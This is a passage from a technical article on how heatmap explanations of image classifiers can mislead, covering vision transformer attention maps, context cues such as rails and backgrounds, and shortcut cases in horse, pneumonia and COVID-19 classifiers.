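Registers removed the high norms, but the highest-scoring patch was still in the wrong place. Shi and colleagues then covered patches in the input images of a transformer trained on class labels. Its accuracy did not fall when they covered more than half of the patches, starting with the highest-scoring ones, but it fell sharply when they started with the lowest-scoring ones.

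In the example of the duck on the pond, the tokens over the water match the network's summary of the image best, yet covering the water makes no difference. Those tokens have picked up information from the duck, so a viewer of the map would wrongly conclude that the classifier relies on the background. The patch score measures similarity to the whole summary rather than a contribution to one class, so it is not a class activation map. Both kinds of map, however, show a token's content at the place where the token started.

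Shi and colleagues call the cause "lazy aggregation". Labels describe only the whole image, most patches are background, and attention connects all the patches, so the easiest way to lower the loss is to spread information about the object into the many background tokens. When they restricted attention in every layer to small windows, the best patch was inside the box in 59.8% of images instead of 50.1%, but classification accuracy fell from 72.3% to 63.9%. Larger patches, which reduce the share of background tokens, had a similar effect, with a similar loss of accuracy. Both results fit the explanation, but each change also weakened the classifier, which could behave differently for other reasons. Baxevanakis and colleagues still consider the cause an open question.

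As a remedy, Shi and colleagues propose building the class token from a selection of patch tokens during training. This raised the score of the transformer trained on class labels from 42.7% to 55.1%, which is still well below the ResNet's score. The method also requires retraining the model.

### Clean maps that leave out the evidence

Registers can make an attention map look better without making it explain the output any better. Lappe and Giese (2025), in *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features*, examined four sizes of DINOv2 with registers, from 21 million to 1.1 billion parameters. In the two smaller models, the class token in the last layer attended mostly to patches, while in the two larger ones it attended more to the registers.

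Lappe and Giese then recomputed the last attention step using only the patches or only the registers. In the smaller models, the patches alone gave almost the same relations between images as the full output. In the largest model, the registers alone came closer to the full output than the patches did. For one photograph, the cosine similarity between the patch-only output and the full output was −0.009, so the two were practically unrelated. They note that the difference is not this extreme for every image.

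An attention map over the patches hides how much weight the registers receive. If the registers receive 90% of the weight and the patches share the other 10%, the software still gives the hottest colour to the highest-weighted patch. The registers must have obtained their information from patches in earlier layers, but the last layer's map does not show which ones. Removing the registers doesn't fully solve the problem. Lappe and Giese found a similar problem in large models without registers, because the residual connection lets the class token carry information forward from earlier layers. They recommend that future models have neither registers nor a residual connection for the class token.

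### The maps that covered whole images

Chowdhury and colleagues tested class activation maps on a Swin V2-B they had trained to recognise 200 species of bird. In their examples, the heat spread over most of the image with every method shown, including the original map, Grad-CAM++ and their own. When they kept only the regions that the original map highlighted, the network's confidence fell by just 3.5% on average. A map that covers nearly the whole image can easily produce such a small drop, so this result is weaker evidence of a faithful map than it would normally be.

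Chowdhury and colleagues suspect that the tokens are only weakly linked to their original patches, since every patch can access all patches in the layer below. They also suspect that all tokens learn similar patterns of attention in such a large model. They did not test either idea. The first idea fits an ordinary vision transformer better than Swin, which limits attention to windows and shifts them between layers. In the experiment by Shi and colleagues, windows improved the location of the best patch. Information can still cross a Swin network over several layers, so the first idea may be right, but the spread could also come from the data or from how the maps were scaled.

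### Transformers that keep features in place

The patch features of some transformers locate objects very well. The clearest case is DINO, the 2021 predecessor of DINOv2, which also learns without labels. Its attention maps lack the bright spots. With DINO's features, LOST places a correct box in 61.9% of PASCAL VOC 2007 images, more than with DINOv2's, even when registers are added. Darcet and colleagues could not determine why DINO is an exception.

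DINOv2's ordinary tokens probably stay local because part of its loss hides some patches and trains the network to predict their content, which favours tokens that describe their own place. In tests by Baxevanakis and colleagues, a linear model could locate an ordinary token of the largest DINOv2 with an average error of 0.67 cells, compared with 14.15 for always guessing the centre. For a mid-sized DeiT-III, trained only on class labels, the average error was 4.29 cells, not much better than the 5.35 for guessing the centre. This suggests that training on class labels does little to make a transformer preserve position. Similarly, convolutional networks can classify well with the cells of their last layer shuffled. The comparison does not prove that DeiT-III's features have moved, because a token could describe its patch accurately without recording where the patch was.

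Good patch features do not guarantee a good heatmap. DINO's tokens separate objects from backgrounds well enough for LOST, which compares patches with one another. But Shi and colleagues found that the patch most similar to DINO's summary of the whole image was outside the object's box more than half of the time. The larger DINOv2 models with registers also have good patch features, but their class token takes much of its information from elsewhere. Of the models Lappe and Giese tested, only the two smaller ones had both clean attention maps and an output that closely followed the patches.

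## Why classifiers learn the surroundings of an object

A heatmap that correctly locates all of a network's evidence can still highlight the water around a duck, because ordinary training does not distinguish an object's own features from features that appear alongside it.

### Rails as a better cue than the train

An invented training set has 1,000 photographs, 100 of which show a train. Rails appear in 95 of the train photographs and in 5 others. One kind of metal panel appears in all 100 train photographs and in 100 others, on buses and shipping containers. The last column gives the accuracy of a classifier that answers "train" whenever it detects the cue.

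| Cue | Images with a train | Images without a train | Probability of a train, given the cue | Accuracy of the cue alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rails | 95 | 5 | 95/100 = 0.95 | 99% |
| Metal panel | 100 | 100 | 100/200 = 0.5 | 90% |

Rails are a far better cue for "train" than the panel, even though only the panel is part of the train. A classifier that relied on the panel alone would be no more accurate than one that never answered "train".

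The training calculation favours rails for the same reason. In a network with global average pooling, the derivative of the loss with respect to the weight between channel $k$ and class $c$ is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_k^c} = (P_c - y_c)\,\bar{A}_k,$$

where $\bar{A}_k$ is the channel's mean and $y_c$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 otherwise. Training therefore raises the weight in proportion to $(y_c - P_c)\,\bar{A}_k$, added up over the images. The formula contains the channel's mean and the error in the prediction, but nothing about what the channel detects.

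Suppose one channel detects rails and another detects panels, and each has a mean of 1 when its cue is present and 0 otherwise. If the network initially gives every image a train probability of 0.1, the sum is $95 \times 0.9 - 5 \times 0.1 = 85$ for rails and $100 \times 0.9 - 100 \times 0.1 = 80$ for panels, so both weights grow at nearly the same rate at first.

Once the network has learned to use the rails, it gives a probability of 0.95 to images with rails and about 0.006 to the rest, which removes most of the error on train images. If none of the 100 other images with a panel shows rails, the sum for panels falls from 80 to about 9, so training strengthens the panel channel far more slowly. The effect is weaker in the other direction. If the network had learned the panel first, the sum for rails would have fallen only from 85 to 47.5. This is only a sketch, since real networks adjust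 their filters and thousands of weights at once, but it shows how a good context cue can slow the learning of the object.

Domeniconi and colleagues note that many ImageNet classes often appear only with particular backgrounds, such as a bird species that people always photograph against trees. They therefore do not accept an outline of the bird as the correct explanation of a classifier's output. To get images with a known correct explanation, they had to make their own by pasting six geometric shapes onto the same range of backgrounds.

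### What image labels cannot teach

*Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right* (Choe, Oh and colleagues, 2020) examines weakly supervised localisation, in which a model learns to find objects from image labels alone. Class activation maps are the standard method for this. The paper treats each value in the map as an estimate of $p(Y=1 \mid M)$, the probability that the image has the label given the image patch $M$ at that location. The method then marks every patch whose value is above a threshold as part of the object.

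Their result rests on several assumptions:

- Every patch shows one cue from a finite list, such as a duck's head, a duck's feet, sky or water, and the cue is all that matters about the patch.
- Patches and their labels are independent draws from one fixed distribution.
- The model knows the exact probability $p(Y=1 \mid M)$ for every cue.
- One threshold applies to all patches.

Under these assumptions, a threshold that separates the object perfectly from the background exists if and only if

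$$\frac{p(Y=1 \mid M_{\text{object}})}{p(Y=1 \mid M_{\text{background}})} \geq 1$$

for essentially every pair of an object cue and a background cue. The proof is short. If every object cue has at least as high a probability as every background cue, the threshold can go between the two groups. If some background cue has a higher probability than some object cue, any threshold low enough to keep the object cue also keeps the background cue.

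In the train example, the ratio for panels and rails is $0.5/0.95 = 0.53$. A threshold of 0.6 keeps the rails and drops the panels, a threshold of 0.4 keeps both, and no threshold keeps only the panels.

This result is strong because it assumes the model has the exact probabilities, which are all it could ever learn about a patch from image labels. More photographs of the same kind or a larger network would only bring a model's estimates closer to 0.5 and 0.95.

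The condition fails less often than the duck example may suggest. Choe and colleagues use a duck's feet as the weak object cue and water as the strong background cue, since photographs of ducks usually show much more water than feet. But if feet appeared only in images labeled "duck", the probability of that label given feet would be 1, however rare feet were, and the probability given water could not be higher. The condition can fail only when the object cue also appears in images without the label, either because another object looks similar, as with the panels on buses, or because the label names only one of several objects in the image.

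Large receptive fields also tend to violate the proof's assumption that a patch shows either object or background. A cell in the last layer of VGG-16 can respond to a region 196 pixels wide, which is enough to tell a train from a bus by its overall shape, but a region that large usually contains both the train and the rails. The proof doesn't cover methods that use other information, such as the outlines of regions or a few human-drawn boxes.

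Choe and colleagues suspected that much of the apparent progress in the field came from researchers using images with bounding boxes to choose thresholds and other settings, even though they trained their models on image labels. When Choe and colleagues gave every method the same small set of boxes, five newer methods showed no major improvement over the original class activation map. A model trained directly on those boxes, ten images per class on ImageNet, did better than all of them. In *A Realistic Protocol for Evaluation of Weakly Supervised Object Localization*, Murtaza, Belharbi and colleagues (2024) later found that localisation declined significantly without boxes, when they chose the model using class labels alone and set the threshold from the image itself.

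The balance of the training images can also change the ratio. Adding 95 photographs of empty track to the invented training set would lower the probability of a train, given rails, from 0.95 to $95/195 = 0.49$, just below the panel's 0.5. Choe and colleagues recommend adding such photographs, as well as more that show the neglected parts of the object.

### Trains with rails and boats with water

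Kolesnikov and Lampert (2016), in *Improving Weakly-Supervised Object Localization By Micro-Annotation*, had already found this failure in real class activation maps. Their maps for trains included the tracks, and their maps for boats included the water. To separate objects from their surroundings, they took all the image regions that the maps for a class had marked as the object and grouped them by the similarity of their features in the network. Most classes had two groups. A person then looked at examples from each group and labeled the group as object or distractor, which took less than six hours for all 1,000 ImageNet classes.

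In 182 of the classes, at least one group was a distractor. Removing the distractors from the maps raised the share of correct boxes in those classes by 4.9 percentage points on average. For speedboats it rose from 42% to 80%, and for snowmobiles from 32% to 60%. A few classes got worse, in some cases because the distractor had helped by accident. For example, a box around a whole person often overlaps a bath towel enough to count as correct.

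Segmentation networks trained on outlines taken from heatmaps learn the same fault. If the outline of a train includes the rails, the network learns to trace rails too. On PASCAL VOC 2012, Kolesnikov and Lampert found significant distractors in two of the 20 classes, boats and trains. After they removed the distractors and retrained the network, the overlap between predicted and true regions on the test images rose by 14.2 points for boats and 18.9 for trains.

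The grouping worked because the network's features already differed between trains and rails. The network lacked information about which group was the train, and a few mouse clicks per class supplied it. The count of 182 classes comes from one modified VGG-16 and relied on a person noticing the distractor, so other networks might give a different number.

### Measuring reliance by swapping backgrounds

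Changing an image's background and seeing whether the prediction changes is a more direct way to measure reliance on context than a heatmap, which may itself be misplaced. In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) built a set of test images from ImageNet to do this. They merged several hundred of its classes into nine broad ones, such as dog, bird, insect and vehicle, with 450 test images each. They then made several versions of every image, removing the object in some and pasting it onto a background from another image in others. The new background came from an image of either the same class or a class chosen at random.

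Pasting alone lowers accuracy, because it leaves rough edges and traces of the old background. Xiao and colleagues therefore measured reliance on the background by comparing the two pasted versions. Both have the same defects, but only the same-class background fits the label. The table gives the accuracy of two ResNet-50 networks, one trained on all of ImageNet and the other only on images from the nine broad classes.

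| Test images | Trained on ImageNet | Trained on nine classes |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 96.2% | 96.3% |
| Background without the object | 17.8% | 43.6% |
| Object on a same-class background | 82.3% | 89.9% |
| Object on a random background | 76.3% | 75.6% |
| Gap between the two pasted versions | 6.0 points | 14.3 points |

The two networks are equally accurate on ordinary images, but the second network's accuracy drops more than twice as much when the background stops matching the object. Across all the architectures tested, this drop was 6 to 14 points for networks trained on ImageNet and 13 to 22 points for networks trained on the nine classes. Xiao and colleagues could not fully explain why training on ImageNet helps. Using finer classes reduced the drop by only 2.3 points, and using more training images made no noticeable difference.

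Networks trained on backgrounds alone classified about 40% to 50% of background-only images correctly, compared with 11% for guessing. Some of this accuracy came from the object, because the box removed from the image reveals the object's size and shape. A network trained only on cut-out objects still classified about 23% of the background-only images correctly.

Xiao and colleagues also searched for the worst background for each object, and for 87.5% of the objects they found one that made the network predict the background's class. The most effective insect background made the network classify 52% of non-insect objects as insects. These are failure rates under deliberate attack, and ordinary photographs would rarely pair objects with such misleading backgrounds.

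They also estimated that a network trained on the original images needs the background to classify about 35% of them. They counted an image if the network classified the original correctly but misclassified the version with a random background. A misleading new background or rough edges may have caused some of those errors, so 35% is probably too high for the share of images in which the object alone is not enough.

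The best evidence that training data cause classifiers' reliance on backgrounds comes from a network trained on objects with random backgrounds. It classified only 15% of background-only images correctly, and its accuracy varied by at most 3.8 percentage points across five test sets with different backgrounds. It was also less accurate than a normally trained network on ordinary images, where the background helps.

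### Current image classifiers

Xiao and colleagues found that more accurate networks made better use of backgrounds but also lost less accuracy when the backgrounds were misleading. However, their newest networks date from around 2019. *How Far Is Too Far?* (Bersch, Tran and Roig, 2026) tested a more varied set of 35 models, including convolutional networks, vision transformers and the caption-trained CLIP, with all 1,000 ImageNet classes as possible answers. It examined whether accuracy falls gradually as the background becomes less suitable.

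Answering that question requires a measure of how well an object suits a background. In the last layer of a classifier, every class has a list of weights, and classes that look alike or share a setting tend to have similar lists. Bersch and colleagues took the cosine similarity between these lists in ten networks, averaged the results, and ranked all classes by their distance from each other. They then removed the objects from 1,137 photographs, filled the holes with an image generator, and pasted in objects from classes at every distance from the original class.

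In all 35 models, accuracy fell steadily as the backgrounds became more distant, by about 9 to 19 percentage points from the closest to the most distant. CLIP followed the same trend. Accuracy was about 12 to 16 points lower for objects on plain black, white or noisy backgrounds than for the original photographs. With the object removed, six representative models still predicted its class in 13.3% of images on average, compared with 0.1% for random guessing.

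Some of that 13.3% may come from the filled holes. Xiao and colleagues had avoided generated fillings because a generator might learn that a gap in a flower usually contains an insect. Bersch and colleagues had a person check every background, which would catch a visible insect but might miss fainter traces of one.

The steady decline also depends on the distance measure. It appeared with several measures based on image classifiers, but not with distances from WordNet, a dictionary that arranges words by meaning, or from CLIP's representations of the class names. A background is therefore unsuitable in this sense when classifiers treat its class as very different from the object's class, which need not match a person's idea of an odd setting. Accuracy fell with distance for most backgrounds, particularly nature scenes, but rose for a smaller number, which more often showed human environments.

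A network can detect an object despite a misleading background and still misclassify the image. Bersch and colleagues examined the patch tokens of one vision transformer, ViT-B/16, and found errors in which many patches pointed to the correct class. In 98.7% of these cases, the correct class was among the network's top five predictions. The background had apparently outweighed the object at the last step, although the researchers do not claim to know the cause.

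### Models trained on images and text

Large models that answer questions about images also rely on context, even though they learn from far more varied data than ImageNet and their training does not consist of assigning one label to each image. In *SpurLens*, Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2025) asked such models questions like "Is there a fire hydrant in the image?" Llama-3.2 recognised hydrants in 96% of street scenes but in only 83% of photographs with unusual settings, such as a warehouse. When there was no hydrant, it was seven times as likely to report one if the photograph showed a street.

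To find such cues automatically, Hosseini and colleagues had GPT-4 list things that often accompany an object, then used an object detector to rank photographs by how clearly each of these cues appeared. They compared a model's answers on the highest-ranked and lowest-ranked photographs. On COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, GPT-4o-mini recognised 88.0% of objects when the cue was present and 67.6% when it was absent. It also reported objects that were not in the photograph 26 times as often with the cue as without it.

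These figures use the cue with the largest effect for each object, so they are higher than an average over all cues would be. The photographs are real, so those without the cue may also differ in other ways, such as how large or clear the object is. Hosseini and colleagues found significant reliance on such cues in all five models they tested, including Qwen-3.5-9B from 2026, but warn against using the results to rank models.

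In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) started from mistakes that GPT-4o had made on existing tests. In one kind, a model says the weather is rainy because someone is holding an umbrella, although the sun is shining. For each suspected cue, they generated ten images with it and ten without it, and kept the cue if it lowered the accuracy of at least one of three models by 30 percentage points or more. This left 124 cues. On the images that contained them, OpenAI's o3 answered 50.0% of questions correctly, compared with 85.5% on ordinary questions from the same tests and 40.7% for guessing.

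Much of that difference arises because Yang and colleagues kept only cues that had already misled a strong model. The counts from their selection process give a better idea of how common the problem is. Of GPT-4o's 11,225 mistakes, checks by the model itself and then by people left 194, under 2%, that a misleading cue could explain. The first check may have missed many, though, because it relied on GPT-4o to recognise its own errors. Apart from Qwen-3.5-9B, the models in these two studies date from 2025 or earlier, and the best current ones may do better.

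### When context is good evidence

The background can still be useful to a classifier. People also use context to recognise things, as Xiao and colleagues note, and may need it when the object is blurred or distorted. *Robust Context-Aware Object Recognition* (Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas, 2025) gives the example of a particular dog, which can be nearly impossible to identify on its own but easy to identify if its owners are in the picture. A spectacled bear with its facial markings partly hidden is also easier to recognise in its natural surroundings.

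In the train example, a classifier that requires both rails and a panel makes five mistakes in 1,000 images, all on trains without visible rails. It would make ten mistakes if it used only the rails and 100 if it used only the panel. Ignoring the rails would therefore make it worse on every collection that resembles the training set. Similarly, when Yang and colleagues trained a model to resist misleading cues, its overall performance fell by 14%.

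The tests with random backgrounds therefore measure how much a classifier relies on the background. Whether that reliance does harm depends on the images the classifier is used on. A network whose accuracy falls by 14 points when ducks appear in kitchens is barely affected if all the photographs it classifies are taken at ponds.

Relying on a context cue causes errors when the link between the cue and the object changes. Suppose a railway company installs the train classifier in a camera beside a track. Of 1,000 new photographs, 100 again show a train, but all 1,000 show rails. The rule that was 99% accurate in training now labels every photograph "train" and is right in 10% of cases. In a factory where new carriages stand on a concrete floor, the same rule would miss every train. The correlation between rails and trains was useful in the original collection but is spurious in these two places.

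Such changes can be hard to foresee. Janouskova and colleagues show a cheetah after a snowfall in South Africa, with a snowy background that suggests a snow leopard. They also mention generated images, which can place any object anywhere, such as a dolphin on the moon. Testing on images from the same source as the training images does not reveal the problem, because both sets contain the same correlations.

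Context can also be the wrong evidence even when its correlation with the object never changes. A segmentation network that includes the rails in its outline of a train is wrong even if every train stands on rails, because the user asked for the extent of the train. The same is true when a user needs to know something about the object itself. Domeniconi and colleagues imagine a set of X-rays in which every tumour image has a small cross at the bottom. A classifier could learn to detect the cross and be right every time. If hospital staff add the cross after they find a tumour, the classifier only repeats their diagnosis, and it will miss the tumour in any new patient whose X-ray they have not yet marked.

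## What the heatmap shows when the classifier relies on context

A heatmap can reveal a cue like the cross on the tumour X-rays, and researchers have found several well-known faults in image classifiers this way, but it can also hide the cue. The region it highlights depends on whether the network relies on the object or its context, and on whether the map locates that evidence accurately, so there are four cases.

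| | Network relies on the object | Network relies on context |
|---|---|---|
| Heat on the object | The map places the evidence correctly. | Cells over the object hold information about the surroundings, Grad-CAM's averaging spreads heat onto the object, or the cue covers the whole image. |
| Heat off the object | Cells over the background hold information about the object, as in many vision transformers, or Grad-CAM's averaging spreads heat onto the background. | The map places the cue correctly. |

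Many networks rely on both the object and its surroundings. The heatmap can then be brightest over a duck even if the water determines whether the network predicts "duck" or "goose".

Heat on the object is weak evidence that the network relies on the object, because networks that rely on context often produce it too. Suppose 90% of the maps from networks that rely on the object have their heat on it, and 60% of the maps from networks that rely on context also have their heat on the object. The second figure is invented, but it could well be high, since photographers tend to put the object in the middle and a large blob of heat in the middle will usually touch it. If both kinds of network are equally common, heat on the object raises the probability that the network relies on it from 50% to only $90/(90+60) = 60\%$. Heat off the object is more informative in this example, because it raises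 the probability that the network relies on context from 50% to $40/(40+10) = 80\%$.

Looking at more maps from the same network may not help much. If its deep layers shift evidence from the water to the duck in one photograph, they may do so in most others.

### A face and a source tag

Selvaraju and colleagues used Grad-CAM to find a cue that a VGG-16 relied on to distinguish doctors from nurses. They had fine-tuned the network on the top 250 image search results for each. It did well on other search results but reached only 82% accuracy on the test set. Its Grad-CAM maps were bright on faces and hair, and it mistook female doctors for nurses and male nurses for doctors. In the search results, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women.

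With those shares, a rule that calls every man a doctor and every woman a nurse is right for 85.5% of the search results. On test images with equal numbers of men and women in each class, it would be right half the time. Selvaraju and colleagues added female doctors and male nurses to the training set and kept the number of images per class the same. The retrained network reached 90% accuracy on a more balanced test set.

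The heatmap in this example highlighted the person, so a viewer who checked only whether it had found the doctor would have approved the network. A highlighted face also doesn't show why the face matters. For instance, the network might have relied on surgical masks if nurses wore them more often. The pattern of mistakes and the count of men and women point to gender.

The other famous example, from *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019), uses layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) rather than a class activation map. LRP works backwards through the model from the class score, dividing it among the inputs of each step until every pixel $p$ has a share $R_p$. The shares add up to the score, $\sum_p R_p = f(x)$. The title refers to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's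 reactions.

Lapuschkin and colleagues used PASCAL VOC 2007 to compare a neural network with a classifier based on Fisher vectors, an older technique that summarises the local patterns in an image as a list of statistics. Both were accurate on horses. For one photograph, the neural network's heatmap was bright on the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector heatmap was brightest in the lower left corner, on a small line of text naming the picture's source. About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag, and researchers had used the dataset for years without noticing.

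They then cut the tag out of the images, which greatly weakened the Fisher vector classifier's prediction of "horse" but left the neural network's almost unchanged. Pasting the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the Fisher vector classifier's prediction from "car" to "horse". These edits show that the tag caused the Fisher vector classifier's prediction, which the heatmap alone could only suggest.

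Neural networks can also learn to rely on the tag. *How Much Can I Trust You?* (2020) describes a VGG-16 trained on the same photographs and explained with a version of LRP that produces a range of heatmaps instead of one. The tag on a horse photograph stayed bright even at the 5th percentile of that range, where a region is bright only if it is bright in nearly all of the heatmaps.

### Pneumonia classifiers that recognised the hospital

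In medicine, cues often come from the way a hospital takes and stores its images. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained networks on chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai Hospital, and kept X-rays from Indiana University for testing. Pneumonia was present in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images, 1.2% of the NIH images and 1.0% of the Indiana images.

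The performance measure was the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a random X-ray with pneumonia gets a higher score than a random one without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. A network trained on both NIH and Mount Sinai images reached 0.931 on new images from the two hospitals together, but 0.805 on Mount Sinai images alone, 0.733 on NIH images alone, and 0.815 on Indiana images.

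The combined figure is higher than either separate one because the hospital predicts the disease. About 91% of the X-rays with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai, and 80% of those without it came from NIH. Suppose a rule ignores the image and ranks every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient. Given a random pair of one patient with pneumonia and one without, it ranks them correctly with probability $0.91 \times 0.80 = 0.73$. In another 25% of pairs, both patients come from the same hospital, and guessing gets half of those right. The total is about 0.86, which matches the 0.861 that Zech and colleagues measured.

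They trained a separate network to recognise which hospital an image came from, and it correctly identified 99.95% of NIH images and 99.98% of Mount Sinai images. Following Zhou and colleagues, they then made class activation maps with 7 by 7 cells and converted the scores in each cell into a probability for each hospital. In 100 NIH images, an average of 35.7 of the 49 cells gave NIH a probability of at least 95%. The corners were especially strong indicators of the hospital. On individual images, the maps highlighted a metal token that technicians place beside the patient to mark left or right.

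Zech and colleagues conclude that most parts of an X-ray contain signs of where it came from. That is plausible, but the cells are weaker evidence for it than they seem. Each cell in the last layer of the network, a DenseNet-121, has a theoretical receptive field about 2,071 pixels wide, and the image is only 224 pixels wide, so some of the 35.7 cells may have gotten their information from the token.

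The maps also explain the network that recognises hospitals, not the ones that detect pneumonia, so they show only that the hospital is easy to identify from an image. To test whether a pneumonia network uses this information, Zech and colleagues built training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In every set, 5% of the patients had pneumonia, and only the share of those cases from each hospital changed.

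| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | AUC, same two hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the hospital an image came from was predictive of the disease, the networks did better at the two familiar hospitals and worse at the third, Indiana. Indiana had only 39 cases of pneumonia, so its results are uncertain, but the rise at the other two is large and clear. This experiment is much better evidence that the networks relied on the hospital than any of the maps are.

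### COVID-19 classifiers

In 2020 many groups trained COVID-19 detectors on X-rays of infected patients from one source and X-rays of uninfected patients from another, so any difference between the sources predicted the label perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt such a detector in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. Their 408 positive images came from an online collection made up largely of figures from publications, and their 112,120 negative images came from NIH. Their networks lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from hospitals in Spain.

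To look for the cause, they used Expected Gradients, which assigns a value to each pixel directly and so does not depend on a coarse grid of cells. It compares the image $x$ with reference images $x'$, here COVID-negative X-rays from the training set:

$$\phi_i(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x',\,\alpha}\left[ (x_i - x'_i)\, \frac{\partial f(x' + \alpha (x - x'))}{\partial x_i} \right],$$

where $\alpha$ is a random number between 0 and 1. In words, the method blends the reference into the image, measures how sensitive the output is to pixel $i$ along the way, and multiplies this by how much the pixel differs.

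The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted the left and right markers, arrows and other annotations, the edges and bottom corners of the image, and the diaphragm. In one X-ray of a COVID-19 patient, the only highlighted region was the diaphragm, which radiologists don't routinely use to assess the disease.

DeGrave and colleagues also swapped the markers between a positive and a negative image and compared the effect with that of swapping 1,000 random patches of the same size. The marker from the positive image raised the log odds of COVID-19 in the negative one by 13.85, which multiplies the odds by about a million. The reverse swap lowered the log odds by 5.63. Moving a negative patient's shoulders to the top corners, where they tended to be in the positive images, raised the log odds by 6.57. All three changes were significantly larger than those from random patches,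 though each comes from a single example.

They also trained a generator to make negative X-rays resemble positive ones, and the reverse. It altered the lungs in medically sensible ways, but it also added or removed markers and changed the brightness of the borders. The detectors reliably assigned the altered images to the new class. This confirms that the generator had changed most of what the detectors use, but it doesn't show how much they rely on the lungs and how much on the markers.

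A test at new hospitals would not have been enough either. Networks could predict a patient's sex, and whether the X-ray beam entered from the front or the back, about as well at new hospitals as at familiar ones. If sex or beam direction is linked to COVID-19 at both the new and familiar hospitals, a detector can rely on it and still pass the external test. The maps were useful here because they suggested which features to swap.

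### Cues that leave little trace on the map

Markers and source tags are small, and they lie well away from the object. Most cues are less convenient. If a cue affects the whole image, such as brightness or noise from a particular scanner, it can raise every cell by a similar amount. Take the duck map from the beginning and suppose that the sharpness of the photograph adds 3 to each cell:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \quad \rightarrow \quad \begin{pmatrix} 7 & 3 \\ 3 & 4 \end{pmatrix}.$$

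The score rises from 1.25 to 4.25, and sharpness now accounts for 71% of it. But software that rescales each map to run from 0 to 1 first subtracts the lowest value. Both maps become 1, 0, 0 and 0.25, so the heatmaps are identical. Zech and colleagues had a mild form of this problem. So many cells supported the correct hospital that the researchers had to subtract the mean from each map before the metal token stood out, which also removed the evidence that the cells had in common.

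Such cues are common in medical data. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that each detect a single property of an X-ray, such as its sharpness. If one of these networks can separate the positive from the negative images in a dataset, the property it detects is a possible shortcut. COVIDx, an openly available COVID-19 collection assembled by computer scientists, contained shortcuts in both sharpness and contrast, while three collections curated by medical professionals contained neither.

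In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) studied a simple detector of manufacturing defects that scores a photograph by its squared distance, pixel by pixel, from photographs of intact products. LRP maps of the detector were bright mostly on the real defects, with some heat scattered over the background that a viewer could easily have dismissed as noise.

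Kauffmann and colleagues then inserted a step that converts the image into frequencies and back again, which leaves the output unchanged but lets LRP assign shares of the score to frequencies as well as pixels. Most of the background heat came from high frequencies, meaning fine variation between neighbouring pixels. They then switched to a method of shrinking the photographs that smooths away this variation. All of the scores fell, and the share of defects that the detector missed rose from 4% to 26%, even though the image quality had improved and the products had not changed.

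Cues on the object cause a different problem, because a heatmap shows where the evidence is but doesn't identify it. The doctor's face is one example, and Zech and colleagues mention another. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube, so many X-rays that show the condition also show a tube. A network that detects tubes would highlight the chest, where the disease is, but would miss patients who have no tube yet. Tubes accompany the condition in every hospital, so testing the network on another hospital's data might not reveal the problem.

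Lapuschkin and colleagues inspected the heatmaps for all 20 PASCAL VOC classes by hand and missed a visible cue that their neural network used. They found it only with an automatic method, SpRAy (spectral relevance analysis), which computes the heatmaps for a whole class and groups those with a similar layout. For horses, SpRAy separated the Fisher vector heatmaps into four groups: one for horses with riders, one for hurdles and other riding equipment, and two for the source tag, in portrait and in landscape photographs. The missed cue appeared in the aeroplane class, where one group of the neural network's heatmaps was bright along the border. The researchers had padded the photographs to make them square, and for aeroplanes the padding was usually plain blue sky. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output.

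Zech and colleagues found that a network could tell whether an X-ray came from Mount Sinai's emergency department or its inpatient wards in all 6,254 X-rays. They discovered only by looking through the images themselves that the two locations used scanners from different manufacturers, and that the hospital's archive stored the emergency images with black and white reversed.

### Cues in models trained without labels

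The defect detector learned only from intact products, without defect labels. Kauffmann and colleagues also studied general models that learn from large image collections without class labels and serve as the base for many classifiers. These models have no class score to draw a class activation map for, so they used BiLRP, an extension of LRP. BiLRP measures how similar the model's representations of two images are and divides that similarity among pairs of regions.

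One of these models was PubMedCLIP, which was trained on medical images and their captions. A COVID-19 classifier built on it had an accuracy of 88.6%, averaged over the two classes. It classified every NIH image correctly, but it gave false positives for 40% of the uninfected patients in the online COVID-19 collection. The BiLRP maps showed that PubMedCLIP represented images of two infected patients as similar largely because both images had text on them.

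CLIP matched two garbage trucks by a logo in the corner of the pictures, while SimCLR and BarlowTwins, two models that learn from images alone, matched the trucks themselves. In photographs of people holding fish, all three responded to the people and hardly at all to the fish. Kauffmann and colleagues attribute much of this to how each model learns. CLIP learns by matching images with captions, and text in a picture helps with that. SimCLR and BarlowTwins learn by recognising crops that come from the same photograph, and a person in the middle appears in most crops.

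They checked these findings by changing the test images:

| Model | Task | Original images | Cue no longer helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | Types of truck | 85.0% | 80.5%, logo on every image |
| SimCLR | Types of fish | 82.2% | 78.6%, people in every image |
| BarlowTwins | Types of fish | 83.1% | 75.6%, people in every image |

The drops are moderate, so the classifiers also used other evidence. The second fish test set is a subset of the first with the classes rebalanced, and it may be harder for other reasons. This matters in practice because any classifier built on such a model can inherit its cue, even if the classifier's developers never see the original training data.

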